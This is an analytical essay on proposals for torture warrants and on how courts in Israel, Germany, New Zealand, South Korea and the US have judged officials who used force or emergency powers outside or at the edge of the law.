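Under the federal torture statute, an interrogator can face up to twenty years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the victim dies. The statute covers only acts outside the United States, so in New York the interrogator would face ordinary charges such as assault.

Kleinig's version of the ban is close to Gross's model, since both keep torture illegal and allow some mercy afterwards. But Gross would let the public excuse the official completely, while Kleinig wants the court to convict him whatever his reasons were.

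### Gross's reply, and what Dershowitz can say to it

Gross answered the proposal in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?* (2004). He agrees with Dershowitz that torture might be morally defensible in a true catastrophe, but he would keep the ban absolute and apply his extra-legal model to officials who break it. He argues that a state that writes its rules for the most extreme case will end up applying them to ordinary ones.

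In the article's conclusion, which Froomkin (2004) reprints in *Oren Gross on Torture*, Gross quotes the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish on whether the burden on officials would be so heavy that only extraordinary circumstances could lead anyone to take the risk: "The answer is of course yes, that's the point." Gross admits that he may be trying to have his "cake and eat it too," because he supports an absolute ban partly on the understanding that it will not always hold. In his defence, he says that he makes the conflict public. He adds that most people expect officials to torture in a genuine catastrophe and, he believes, hope they will.

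That last remark worried Froomkin, a law professor who otherwise largely agreed. An official who knows what the public hopes for has less reason to fear its verdict, and Gross relies on that fear. A reader who commented on Froomkin's post added that the public can judge the act only if it knows why the interrogator suspected the prisoner and what the information achieved, and that the government would probably classify both.

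Much of Dershowitz's case against acting outside the law does not apply to Gross, who wants officials to confess and stand trial. Dershowitz attacks people who would let officials torture "off the books," such as the lawyer Floyd Abrams, and Judge Richard Posner, who would keep the ban but not enforce it in extreme circumstances.

Dershowitz has a more effective reply to Scarry, who would let a jury decide whether the torturer had done the right thing. He calls this naive, because no jury would convict a torturer who turned out to be right, however weak or bigoted his reasons, while some juries would convict one who had excellent evidence but turned out to be wrong. For example, one interrogator might pick a prisoner because of his accent and happen to find a bomb, while another might act on a detailed confession that proves false. A jury would probably acquit the first and might convict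 the second. A judge considering a warrant would not know the outcome, and should refuse the first interrogator's request and approve the second's.

This is the best argument for deciding in advance, and it applies to Gross's model too. A court can instruct jurors to try to ignore what happened later, but voters receive no such instruction. If the public punishes bad luck instead of recklessness, Gross's deterrent gives officials little reason to check their evidence.

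Dershowitz compares the choice to the decision American officials faced on the morning of September 11 about whether to let the air force shoot down hijacked passenger planes. He argues that nobody would want to leave that decision to a pilot and then put the pilot before a jury. The comparison supports giving the decision to a senior official who will answer for it, but it gives little support to involving a judge, since no one suggests that the president should have asked a court.

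Dershowitz also answers Justice Jackson's "loaded weapon" warning in *Korematsu*. He says that by openly approving the exclusion of Japanese Americans, the Supreme Court gave later generations a famous mistake to avoid. If it had refused to review the order, governments would have learned that courts do not interfere in emergencies. There is some truth in this, but the Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018, in a case in which it upheld another president's restrictions on entry to the country.

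### Would a confident official need a warrant?

Scarry thinks that Dershowitz, in proposing torture warrants, underestimates how willing people are to sacrifice themselves for others. Dershowitz asks audiences to raise their hands if they think officials would torture to stop a bomb, and nearly everyone does. Scarry suggests then asking whether someone who could save hundreds of thousands of people would give up her own freedom or life to do it, and expects as many hands to go up. She reasons that many more people have died for others, as soldiers do, than have shown they would torture, so there is no need to promise immunity to someone who tortures to save lives.

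The prospect of prison would also make interrogators test their own beliefs. An interrogator who would torture a prisoner, but isn't sure enough to go to prison for it, has reason to doubt that the prisoner knows anything. Scarry considers this test quicker and more accurate than finding a judge to sign a warrant, unless the judge agrees to go to jail as well.

Her first point is persuasive for the extreme case, where the stakes are so high that a prison sentence should not matter. Her test is less reliable because it measures the interrogator's confidence, and confident people, including fanatics, are often wrong. A second person who has not spent days hunting the suspect might notice a weakness in the evidence, which is the main reason for requiring search warrants. The test also needs a real threat of punishment, and the near-automatic reimbursement of American officers suggests that many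 would expect to be spared.

Scarry also doubts that officials can recognize the right prisoner. In the two and a half years after September 11, she reports, the United States detained about 5,000 foreign nationals as suspected terrorists. It charged three of them with terrorism-related acts, and courts acquitted two of the three. These figures show how badly a frightened government can choose its suspects, although the detainees were caught in a wide sweep and probably few of them resembled Strauss's prisoner, who has confessed.

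### Would warrants reduce torture?

Strauss predicted that warrants would lead to more torture. Dershowitz replies that she has no evidence and that he would reconsider his proposal if she turned out to be right. He cannot see how warrants could increase torture, since a warrant "simply imposes an additional level of prior review."

Requiring warrants would reduce torture if torture were already legal. Because it is illegal, a warrant would add a review but also remove a prohibition, and some officials who now obey the law would apply for one. Suppose interrogators now torture 100 prisoners a year in secret, and a new court approves 40 applications. In 25 of these cases the interrogators would have tortured the prisoner anyway, and in the other 15 they would have obeyed the ban. With these 15 new cases, the total falls only if the new system also prevents at least 16 of the remaining 75 secret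 ones.

After photographs showed American soldiers abusing detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, low-ranking soldiers said they had followed hints from above, and their superiors denied giving any orders. Dershowitz argues in *Tortured Reasoning* that neither excuse would work if the only valid permission were a signed warrant. This is plausible as long as prosecutors charge people who torture without a warrant, but prosecutors willing to do that could enforce the existing ban on torture.

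His first and third premises are also hard to reconcile. If officials will torture even when the law forbids it, they will also do so after a judge refuses a warrant. Dershowitz could answer that officials are this determined only in real emergencies and would accept a refusal when the evidence is weak. But then the warrant would make little difference in ticking-bomb cases and would mainly affect lesser ones, in which he agrees that nobody should be tortured.

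Lawyers can avoid the warrant requirement by redefining torture. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. Interrogators who relied on that definition would rarely have needed a torture warrant. The memo also gave them something like the executive approval that Dershowitz would accept, but it was secret and covered a whole range of methods. Scheppele recounts that the administration disowned parts of the memo after it leaked in June 2004, and that the CIA then suspended its harsh techniques. Publicity restrained the interrogators more than advance approval had, which supports Dershowitz's second premise and weakens his third.

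Strauss also imagined that the terrorist resists until the police torture his four-year-old son in front of him. A rule that lets the end justify the means would allow this. Dershowitz agrees that no decent country should do it, and thinks a judge is more likely than a police officer to insist on distinguishing guilty from innocent victims. He is probably right about most judges. But he bases this distinction, like the ban on lethal methods, on moral principle and not on his argument about accountability. A judge who took the ticking bomb seriously would be under pressure to ignore the distinction.

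### Does official approval erode restraint?

Kleinig argues that wherever governments have used the ticking bomb to justify torture, they have gone on to torture in other cases. If torture is right to save three million lives, people will ask whether it is right to save a hundred, and then one. He mentions a comparison between officially approving torture and giving clean needles to drug users, which accepts a practice to make it less harmful, but he finds that the comparison fails. He thinks official approval makes torture look respectable, and that governments would still torture secretly without approval in other cases.

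Allen also argues that the warrant is inconsistent because it is supposed to work in an emergency and also make a judge examine the evidence closely. If the judge takes time, the bomb goes off, and if the court cuts the paperwork to save time, the review means little. Calling this an inconsistency goes too far, since judges do approve urgent searches by telephone. But it is a serious practical difficulty, because Dershowitz designed the warrant for the cases with the least time.

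Allen also cites Kreimer's warning that agents would apply for warrants in doubtful cases. They might be blamed for an attack if they didn't apply, and applying would pass the responsibility to the judge. The judge would share that responsibility with the agent, the doctor and the officials who wrote the rules. Holocaust scholars have found that people resist cruelty less when a bureaucracy divides the work in this way.

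The historical evidence is inconclusive. Dershowitz points to England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, where the Privy Council authorized torture case by case, mostly to uncover plots. Allen replies that the English practice was short-lived and never became a regular part of the legal system. Torture lasted much longer in France, where it was a regular part of legal procedure. The comparison suggests that torture is harder to abolish once courts use it routinely, but also that a small, central system of warrants can stay small, as Dershowitz hopes. Allen concedes that the Israeli experience is inconclusive too, because Israel never formally legalized torture.

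In *Torture and Positive Law*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2004) calls the prohibition of torture a "legal archetype," a rule that stands for a wider commitment, in this case to breaking the link between law and brutality. He argues that a state that weakens such a rule also damages the other rules that depend on the same commitment. For example, a judge who has approved torture with a needle might find it harder to explain why the police may not beat a confession out of a burglar.

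Other philosophers doubt that the argument is so strong. *Reflections on Waldron's Archetypes* (2011) concludes that its force is limited, partly because the archetype matters to the integrity of the law only if "brutality" is defined broadly. American law, which allows executions, has not given up brutality in that sense. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, thinks Waldron's arguments for absolute moral prohibitions either rest on religious belief or show only that a strict rule has better results. If she is right about the second kind, the dispute is again about consequences. *Heaven*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that Waldron's argument is about law and leaves open whether an official might be justified in torturing outside it. Gross can therefore accept Waldron's argument against Dershowitz.

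### The record of the surveillance court

Nobody has tried torture warrants in a modern democracy, so both sides look to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress created this secret court in 1978 to approve wiretaps, and later searches, aimed at foreign spies and terrorists. Dershowitz believes that requiring the court's approval reduces surveillance. He thinks no judge today would allow the Kennedy administration's wiretaps of Martin Luther King's telephones in the early 1960s, when an attorney general could approve a national security wiretap alone. In August 2001 the government was holding Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who later pleaded guilty to conspiring with the September 11 hijackers. Its lawyers did not apply to the court for a warrant, because they expected it to refuse.

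The court's early figures seem to count against his proposal. Scarry reports one refusal in about 25,000 applications over 25 years. Kleinig finds that the court approved all 1,228 applications in 2002, two of them only after an appeal, and 1,724 of 1,727 in 2003. More recently, the court has refused applications more often. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected 26 applications completely and 50 partly in 2017, compared with 21 rejections in its first four decades.

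Part of that jump probably comes from a change in counting. Under a 2015 law, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes figures that count a proposal as denied if the government drops it after learning that the judge will reject it. The older figures left such cases out. The office reports 352 applications for 2024. The court rejected none of them completely but changed or partly rejected about a quarter.

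The effect of the counting method is clearest for 2025, for which the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives both sets of figures. The government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and the court approved surveillance in every one. But of all 257 proposals for surveillance or searches, the court accepted 157 as written (61 percent), modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three completely. The court therefore does more than approve requests automatically, though it refuses only about one in a hundred outright.

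Approval rates cannot show whether the warrant requirement reduces surveillance, because they leave out requests that agents never made. Suppose agents would like to tap 1,000 people, drop 700 because they expect a judge to object, and win approval for 299 of the other 300. The approval rate is about 99.7 percent, but the requirement has prevented 70 percent of the wiretaps. If they had applied for all 1,000 and won 997, the approval rate would be about the same, but the requirement would have prevented almost none. Dershowitz makes this point in a footnote, and it is a fair answer to Scarry.

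Kleinig suspected a third possibility, that agencies with doubtful cases avoided the court. Events soon supported him. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that President George W. Bush had been letting the National Security Agency intercept some Americans' international communications without the court's approval since shortly after September 11, even though the court almost never refused a request.

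Torture warrants would resemble surveillance warrants in that a judge would usually hear only the government's side, in secret, and the public would have trouble checking the decision. Scarry adds that search warrants have historically protected officers from lawsuits, so a warrant can end the inquiry into what an officer did.

The differences mostly make torture harder to supervise than surveillance. The surveillance court normally receives a proposed application at least seven days ahead, and most of the court's changes to applications result from the exchange that follows. With five hours left, a judge would have little time to ask questions. A judge can also stop a wiretap that produces nothing and order the agency to destroy the recordings, but no one can undo torture, and a prisoner who knows nothing has no way to prove it.

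Judges may be more reluctant to approve torture than a wiretap. When Dershowitz presented his idea in Israel, judges there were horrified at the thought of signing such orders. But a judge who refuses risks letting a city be destroyed. If the police say that a nuclear bomb threatens a million people, torture with even a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping it would save a thousand lives on average. A judge who reasons that way will sign on almost any evidence, so the law would have to set a minimum probability that applies however many lives are at stake, and Dershowitz does not propose one.

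## Officials judged afterwards by courts in Israel, Germany and New Zealand

Interrogators in Israel and police in Germany have used or threatened violence to save lives, without anything like a torture warrant. For nine days in 2020, New Zealand's government told almost the whole population to stay at home without legal authority to do so. Courts in all three countries later ruled on these acts. In Israel and Germany, the officials relied on the necessity defence, a plea in a criminal trial that an unlawful act was necessary to prevent a greater harm.

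### Israel, 1987 to 1999

In 1987 the Israeli government asked a commission under Moshe Landau, a retired president of the Supreme Court, to examine Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence agency. Its interrogators had used force on Palestinian suspects for years and had lied about it in court when defendants challenged their confessions. The commission refused to leave this work in "the twilight shadows of the law" and condemned the hypocrisy of praising the rule of law while ignoring what interrogators did. It decided that interrogators who needed information to save lives could use psychological pressure and "a moderate degree of physical pressure." The pressure had to be proportionate to the danger and could not amount to torture. An interrogator who was prosecuted could plead necessity.

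The commission put the detailed limits in a secret part of its report, so the public knew that Shin Bet could use force but not what kind. A committee of ministers then approved a "Permissions Procedure," under which senior officers could allow physical methods in a particular case. Interrogators shook suspects so hard that their heads swung back and forth. In the "shabach" position, a suspect sat on a low chair that tilted forward, with his hands tied behind him and a sack over his head, while loud music played, often for hours. One man died after interrogators shook him. The state blamed a very rare complication and said that shaking was a last resort. But HaMoked, an Israeli group that represents Palestinians, estimated from data for 1996 and 1997 that Shin Bet had tortured 85 percent of the Palestinians it interrogated. If the true figure was close to that, interrogators were routinely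 using methods meant for ticking-bomb cases.

The Supreme Court of Israel ended the procedure in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). Its president, Aharon Barak, wrote that officials may infringe a person's liberty only if a statute allows it. Shin Bet interrogators had the same power to question suspects as the police, who may not shake people or tie them in painful positions.

The state replied that the necessity defence supplied the missing authority. It argued that if hurting a prisoner to find a bomb is not a crime, Shin Bet may tell its staff in advance when to do it. Barak was willing to assume that an interrogator could plead necessity in a ticking-bomb case, but he denied that the plea gave anyone authority. The defence covers one person's improvised reaction to an unpredictable event, and a court considers it only afterwards, so it does not authorize an agency to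 write rules for a situation it expects to recur. If Israel wanted interrogators to use force, its parliament, the Knesset, would have to pass a statute.

All nine judges agreed that the methods were illegal, but one, Yaakov Kedmi, wanted to suspend the ruling for a year so that the attorney general could approve exceptions in ticking-bomb cases. Terrorist attacks had killed 121 people and injured 707 between January 1996 and mid-May 1998. The Knesset passed a law on Shin Bet in 2002, but it did not authorize interrogators to use physical force.

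This outcome was close to Gross's extra-legal measures model. The prohibition stayed in force, and an interrogator who broke it would have to answer for it later. But Barak conceded that an act could be "immediately necessary" even if the bomb would not explode for days or weeks, as long as the danger was certain and there was no other way to prevent it. He also said the attorney general could set guidelines on when interrogators who claimed necessity would not stand trial.

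### How the defence became a procedure

Attorney General Elyakim Rubinstein issued his guidelines seven weeks later. He would consider not prosecuting an interrogator who had needed vital information to prevent a concrete danger, had no reasonable alternative and used reasonable means. He would also consider which superiors had approved the act, and he advised Shin Bet to write internal rules for consulting them. He wrote that interrogators acted for the state and deserved "an appropriate measure of legal certainty," but Gross would deny them that certainty.

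The Supreme Court upheld these guidelines in *Abu Ghosh v. Attorney General* (2017). According to Lawfare's *Back to the 'Ticking Bomb' Doctrine*, the interrogation of Abu Ghosh, a Palestinian detainee, had led to the discovery of two bomb laboratories and an explosive vest hidden in Tel Aviv. The judges confirmed that necessity could never excuse torture as international law defines it. However, the state maintained that the attorney general decides which methods count as torture, which weakens this limit. In a United Nations (2018) statement, Nils Melzer, the special rapporteur on torture, said the ruling gave interrogators a "license to torture."

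The danger was less specific in *Tbeish v. Attorney General*, which the Supreme Court of Israel decided in 2018. Firas Tbeish, a Hamas member, had been in detention for ten months when new intelligence suggested that his group planned another attack and that he knew where it kept more than ten weapons. In September 2012, after days of ordinary questioning, interrogators twice used what the state called "special means" on him. He told them about hidden weapons and gave them information that helped lead another suspect to confess to planning a kidnapping.

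Tbeish said that interrogators had beaten him, held him in painful positions and shaken him until he lost consciousness. They denied most of this. At a hearing without his lawyers, the judges learned what the special means were, and they concluded that he had not proved torture. Justice Isaac Amit admitted that this was not a classic ticking bomb case, and nobody knew when the attack would take place. But the judges relied on the 1999 distinction between an immediate act and an immediate danger, and accepted the attorney general's decision not to open a criminal investigation.

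Tbeish's lawyers argued that necessity is a defence for trial, so the interrogator could raise it only after being investigated and charged. Justice Yosef Elron replied that there is no reason to start proceedings "when the result is already known." The lawyers also argued that the consultation rules amounted to permission in advance. The state answered that superiors could not authorize special means but could give their opinion that a situation required them. The judges saw consultation as a safeguard, because senior officials know more and could face prosecution themselves.

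Chachko (2018), in *Tabish v. Attorney General and the Legal Framework Governing Physical Coercion*, calls the state's distinction "somewhat puzzling" and concludes that the necessity defence now works as authorization in practice. By December 2018, she writes, hundreds of complaints of physical abuse had led to one criminal investigation, reportedly into a sexual assault on a Palestinian woman during a search. In 2019, Samer Arbeed, a suspect in a fatal bombing, was taken from interrogation to hospital with broken ribs and kidney failure. The attorney general opened another investigation, which he closed without charges in January 2021.

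Even if "hundreds" of complaints means only 200, just one led to an investigation, a rate of half of one percent. Some complaints are no doubt false or exaggerated, but an interrogator who consults his superiors and follows the rules has little reason to fear a trial. The 1999 ruling still had an effect. Chachko accepts that Shin Bet has used physical methods much less since then, and the state says the agency uses them in a tiny percentage of interrogations.

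### Germany: the Frankfurt threat of 2002

On September 27, 2002, a law student, Magnus Gäfgen, lured 11-year-old Jakob von Metzler into his flat in Frankfurt and suffocated him. He demanded a million euros from the boy's parents. The police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him. He told them that other people were holding the boy.

Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, thought the boy might still be alive somewhere without food. He ordered his officers to hurt Gäfgen if necessary to make him talk. The European Court of Human Rights' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) records that the heads of department on the case resisted this order three times, proposing to question Gäfgen further and confront him with the boy's family. On the morning of October 1, Daschner turned to a detective, Ortwin Ennigkeit, who threatened Gäfgen that a specially trained officer would cause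 him severe pain. After about ten minutes, Gäfgen told him where the body was.

Many of the assumptions in the ticking-bomb scenario were true here. The police had the right man, he knew the answer, and he gave it quickly and truthfully. But the boy had been dead for days, so no interrogation could have saved him.

Daschner wrote a note for the police file the same day, taking responsibility for the order. He explained that a doctor would have supervised the treatment, that it would have left no injury, and that his only purpose was to save the child. These conditions resemble the ones Dershowitz proposed for a torture warrant, except that no judge had approved the plan.

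In December 2004 the Frankfurt Regional Court convicted Ennigkeit of coercion and Daschner of inciting a subordinate to commit it. The judges rejected the necessity defence. The German constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and they held that nothing can be weighed against it, not even a child's life. The court set fines of €3,600 for Ennigkeit and €10,800 for Daschner, payable only if they offended again.

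The judges were lenient because the two men had wanted only to save the boy and were exhausted and under great pressure, and because Daschner had admitted what he did. They weighed against the men that Daschner had first given the order the evening before, so he had not acted on impulse, and that both had put Gäfgen's murder conviction at risk. The judges thought that a conviction without an enforceable fine was enough to show that such orders are illegal. Daschner later became chief of the police headquarters for technology, logistics and administration.

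Gäfgen, who was serving a life sentence, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. The court held that the threat was inhuman treatment, though not severe enough to be torture, and that no emergency could justify it. It called the fines "almost token" and found that they lacked "the necessary deterrent effect". It also criticized the long delay in Gäfgen's claim for compensation and Daschner's new post, saying that states should normally dismiss officers convicted of such offences. In 2011 a Frankfurt court awarded Gäfgen €3,000.

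Six judges of the European Court of Human Rights dissented in part. They pointed out that German courts had already recognized the violation, and asked what useful purpose the judgment served. The majority's answer is convincing on deterrence, because a future police chief who studied the case would learn that he might be convicted and transferred but would pay nothing and could still be promoted.

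However, a harsher penalty could discourage the confessions that Gross's model depends on. The European judges allowed for this by saying that prison would suit officers who commit brutal acts and hide them, but not Daschner. A state could, for example, dismiss and fine an officer who reports his own act, and imprison one who conceals it. The Frankfurt court also rewarded Daschner for his honesty, but it reduced his penalty too much.

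The European judgment also limits what the public may forgive, a limit Gross declined to set. A European state would breach its duty to punish torture if an official who tortured a prisoner faced no consequences.

### New Zealand's first nine days of lockdown

New Zealand went into lockdown on March 26, 2020, when it had a few hundred known cases of Covid-19. An order under the Health Act had closed most businesses and banned outdoor gatherings. It did not require people to stay at home, but Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and other officials told the public that they had to. On April 3 the director-general of health, Ashley Bloomfield, issued an order that did require it.

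Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer who had once drafted legislation for the government, challenged the lockdown in court. In *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health* (August 2020), three High Court judges ruled that officials had limited New Zealanders' rights for nine days without a legal basis. They also found that staying at home had been a necessary, reasonable and proportionate response to the virus. They rejected Borrowdale's other arguments, which if accepted would have made much of the rest of the lockdown unlawful, and he lost an appeal on those points in 2021.

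The judges answered separately the two questions Gross wants to keep apart. They thought the government had made the right choice but still declared that it had broken the law. The declaration carried no penalty. Parliament had already passed a statute in May 2020 giving ministers express powers to control the epidemic. In October Ardern's Labour Party won half the vote and the first single-party majority since the country adopted proportional representation. Bloomfield received a knighthood in the 2023 New Year honours.

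The response to Covid was a central issue in the election, but voters were judging the response as a whole, and the missing order was a minor part of it. The result therefore does not clearly amount to ratification. Voters might have felt differently about an unlawful lockdown that had failed.

The case is also weak evidence that governments sometimes need to break the law. The judges upheld the order of April 3, so Bloomfield could have issued a lawful order on the first day. Gross's model is for officials who have no lawful option.

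### Disclosure

None of the officials in these cases disclosed everything that Gross's model requires. New Zealand's government announced its measures on national television but presented them as law, so people who obeyed did not know they had a choice. Daschner recorded his order before anyone had complained, but his note went into a police file, and prosecutors opened their investigation only after Gäfgen made allegations. At his trial, Daschner argued that the order was justified instead of admitting that he had broken the law.

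Israeli interrogators disclose their acts to other officials. The attorney general receives a report when they use physical methods for which they may need the necessity defence, and the judges in *Tbeish* read the secret guidelines. The public can read neither the guidelines nor the description of the methods, so voters who wanted to approve or punish what interrogators did to Tbeish would not know what it was.

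### Can a court stand in for the public?

McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, argues that courts rather than the public should judge emergency acts. He mentions *Borrowdale* only briefly, quoting the judges' remark that in a crisis "keeping a weather eye on the rule of law assumes particular importance." He finds this position intuitive but not the only one possible, and then criticizes Gross's model without testing it on *Borrowdale*.

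One of his criticisms is that Gross assumes a utilitarian view of ethics, in which a large enough benefit to the majority can justify any harm to a few. This is only partly fair, because although Gross appeals to the greatest good, his "tragic question" is not utilitarian.

McCardle's objection about victims is stronger. Gross lets voters and several institutions judge the official, and no rule determines whose verdict is final. A victim might win damages in court, only for the public to turn against the ruling and the legislature to indemnify the official. The victim might keep the money but would lose the public recognition that the state had wronged him.

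The German case supports this objection. Oette recalls in *Gäfgen before the European Court of Human Rights* that when the London-based human rights group Redress intervened in the case to defend the ban on torture, members of the German public accused it of trying to protect a child murderer. Gäfgen could hardly have expected these people to judge his treatment fairly. The courts recognized that the police had wronged him, but left his life sentence in place.

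McCardle would let the executive act against written law if a court finds that the act agrees with fundamental constitutional principles. The court would ask whether the danger was imminent and obvious to a reasonable citizen, whether it threatened democratic society or the rights of many people, and whether any realistic alternative existed. It would then weigh the need against the damage to rights. Unlike Gross's model, McCardle's test makes a justified act lawful in a wider sense, even though it breaks a statute.

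If the *Borrowdale* judges had used this test, they could have found the lockdown justified from the first day, since they thought it necessary and proportionate. But they would also have had to consider whether the government could realistically have issued a proper order instead. By declaring the nine days unlawful, they gave the next government more reason to get the order right than if they had ruled that constitutional principles filled the gap.

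Judges may also be too willing to trust the executive. McCardle replies that British and American courts have become less deferential on national security since the Second World War, and cites rulings on terrorism suspects after 2001. Israel's record is less encouraging. In 1999 its judges banned interrogation methods that the government called indispensable, but in 2018 they relied on secret evidence and placed a heavy burden on Tbeish, the man who complained. They also supported their finding of necessity by pointing to what he had revealed, so judges can evidently judge interrogators by results, as Dershowitz feared juries would.

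### When a defence becomes permission

*Torture Warrants, Self-Defense, and Necessity* (Allhoff, 2013) compares four ways the law might justify torture in an extreme case: civil disobedience, torture warrants, self-defence and necessity. Allhoff prefers the necessity defence, arguing that warrants could make abuse easier, whereas the defence can allow for an extreme emergency and still hold the interrogator accountable. He adds that justifying torture legally does not mean endorsing it morally.

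Without a warrant, the interrogator has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, knowing that a court may disagree. Unlike Gross's model, the defence also gives him a known legal standard, so his fate does not depend on how popular he or his victim is.

But a known standard also makes the outcome easier to predict, as happened in Israel. Once the attorney general had listed the conditions for not prosecuting, Shin Bet could train its staff to meet them. Interrogators could ask their superiors whether a case qualified, and each decision not to prosecute showed them what would be acceptable next time. Chachko thinks the consultation rules were almost unavoidable. It would make no sense to forbid an interrogator to ask a more experienced officer before using force, and any large agency needs procedures. The result still resembles a warrant system, except that an official of the same agency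 gives the opinion and no judge sees the evidence first.

Elron also remarked that some legal theorists regard necessity as a justification, not just an excuse. An excuse spares the interrogator punishment but leaves the act a crime, while a justification means he committed no crime. If Israeli courts adopted the second view, it would largely undermine the idea that force is forbidden and that an interrogator who uses it needs forgiveness.

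Allhoff's proposal could meet this objection if a court had to hear the plea. The state could require a criminal investigation every time an interrogator used force, and let only a judge decide whether necessity excused it. This would be slower and would put some interrogators on trial for justified force, but they would have to convince someone outside the executive. Tbeish's lawyers asked for something close to this, and the Israeli judges refused.

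Chachko suggests that if the defence already works as authorization, Israel might do better to pass a narrow statute that keeps the general ban, states the rare exceptions and provides for proper oversight. That would be more honest than the present arrangement and easier to supervise. But it would also give interrogators the legal authority that the judges denied them in 1999, and strict conditions in the statute might not restrain them, since the Permissions Procedure also had strict conditions on paper.

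## Constitutional emergency powers in South Korea and the United States

South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of the National Assembly, the country's parliament, demands it. In December 2024 the Assembly used this rule to end martial law about six hours after it was declared. The Assembly could not have done so if soldiers had kept enough legislators out of the building.

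### Six hours in Seoul

According to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:23 p.m. on December 3, 2024, the first such declaration by a South Korean president in 44 years. Yoon accused the opposition parties, which controlled the Assembly, of sympathizing with North Korea. The measure took effect at 11 p.m., according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*. The army's first decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

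Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, had already called legislators to the building, and the leader of Yoon's own party joined the call. Police and troops blocked the entrances, so some members climbed the fences. After midnight, soldiers broke a window to get inside, and parliamentary staff piled furniture in the hallways to slow them. At 1:02 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law (The Korea Times, 2025). Soldiers soon began to leave, but Yoon did not lift the decree until about 4:30.

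The motion needed 151 votes, a majority of the Assembly's 300 members, regardless of attendance. Opposition parties held 192 seats and could have passed it alone, but 18 members of Yoon's party also voted for it. Yoon could not dissolve the Assembly, whereas Hindenburg had defeated a similar check in Article 48 of the Weimar constitution by dissolving the Reichstag.

The constitution in force in May 1980 also let legislators vote to end martial law, and they planned to meet on May 20 to consider doing so. Troops under General Chun Doo-hwan closed the building, and no vote took place. In 2024, soldiers could have stopped the legislature from ending martial law by keeping out 40 of the 190 members who attended.

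Many of the soldiers did not try very hard. An officer at the command that controls the airspace over central Seoul delayed their helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight. The general in charge of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break in and drag the legislators out, but the soldiers never dragged any out. Thousands of citizens gathered outside, and some blocked troops and vehicles. The Constitutional Court later credited the quick vote to the citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

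The constitution's text and the disobedience reinforced each other. Before the vote, a soldier who ignored an order had to rely on his own view that the decree was illegal. After it, he could point to a constitutional provision that required the president to lift martial law. The provision also gave legislators and protesters an obvious goal, since they knew which building members had to enter and roughly how many were needed.

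The constitution also requires the president to consult the Cabinet before declaring martial law, but this check failed. Yoon called only 11 Cabinet members to his office. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that several of them testified that he told them his decision instead of asking their opinion. Unlike most members of the Assembly, these ministers owed their jobs to Yoon.

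### Removal and punishment

Impeachment requires two-thirds of the Assembly, or 200 votes. The first attempt, on December 7, failed because nearly all of Yoon's party boycotted it. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, with three abstentions and eight invalid ballots, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025, finding that he had no legal grounds for martial law and had not followed the required procedure. Lee won the election to replace him.

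South Korea's constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution for most crimes, but not for insurrection or treason. Prosecutors could therefore charge Yoon in January 2025, while he was still formally president. The main criminal cases connected with martial law stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Case | Latest ruling | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Leading an insurrection | Life imprisonment, February 2026 | Appeal ruling due January 26, 2027 |
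| Bypassing the Cabinet, falsifying the proclamation and resisting arrest | Seven years, upheld by the Supreme Court in July 2026 | Final |
| Sending drones over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law | 23 years, cut from 30 on appeal in December 2026 | Open to further appeal |
| Lying in a former prime minister's trial | Acquittal, upheld by the Supreme Court in November 2026 | Final |

The judges in the insurrection trial found that Yoon had sent troops to paralyze parliament and arrest leading politicians. The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026) reports that prosecutors consider the life sentence too lenient and have asked the appeal court for the death penalty. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) describes the drone case, in which prosecutors say he ordered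 flights in October 2024 to provoke North Korea. If the charge is right, he tried to create the emergency that would have justified his emergency powers.

Courts have treated his subordinates unevenly. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 15-year sentence for Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, and ordered a retrial. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026), the judges counted Han's efforts after the declaration, such as pressing ministers to sign the decree, as taking part in the insurrection, but did not convict him for suggesting a Cabinet meeting beforehand. In October a lower court had acquitted two former generals because prosecutors had not shown that the generals meant to undermine the constitutional order.

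Yoon has never asked for forgiveness and maintains, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026), that martial law was within his constitutional authority and that he wanted to alert the public to a crisis in government. His sentences are good evidence that officials who hold legal emergency powers can be punished for misusing them, although Oren Gross worries that such officials face no consequences. The sentences are harsher than anything the American officers, German police or Israeli interrogators faced. A life sentence may still be a weaker deterrent than it appears, because a court sentenced Chun to death in 1996 for seizing power and a president pardoned him the next year.

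### Why American emergencies last

American presidents declare emergencies far more often than South Korean presidents do, and most of these declarations involve no troops. In 1973 a Senate committee began investigating emergency powers and found four forgotten emergencies still in force. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts in a History.com article. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which also set rules for new ones.

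Under the US National Emergencies Act, a president declares an emergency by publishing a proclamation and specifying which statutes he will use. Congress did not define "emergency" in the Act. The declaration expires after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice. The powers come from more than a hundred other laws. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, they include waiving rules on dumping garbage at sea.

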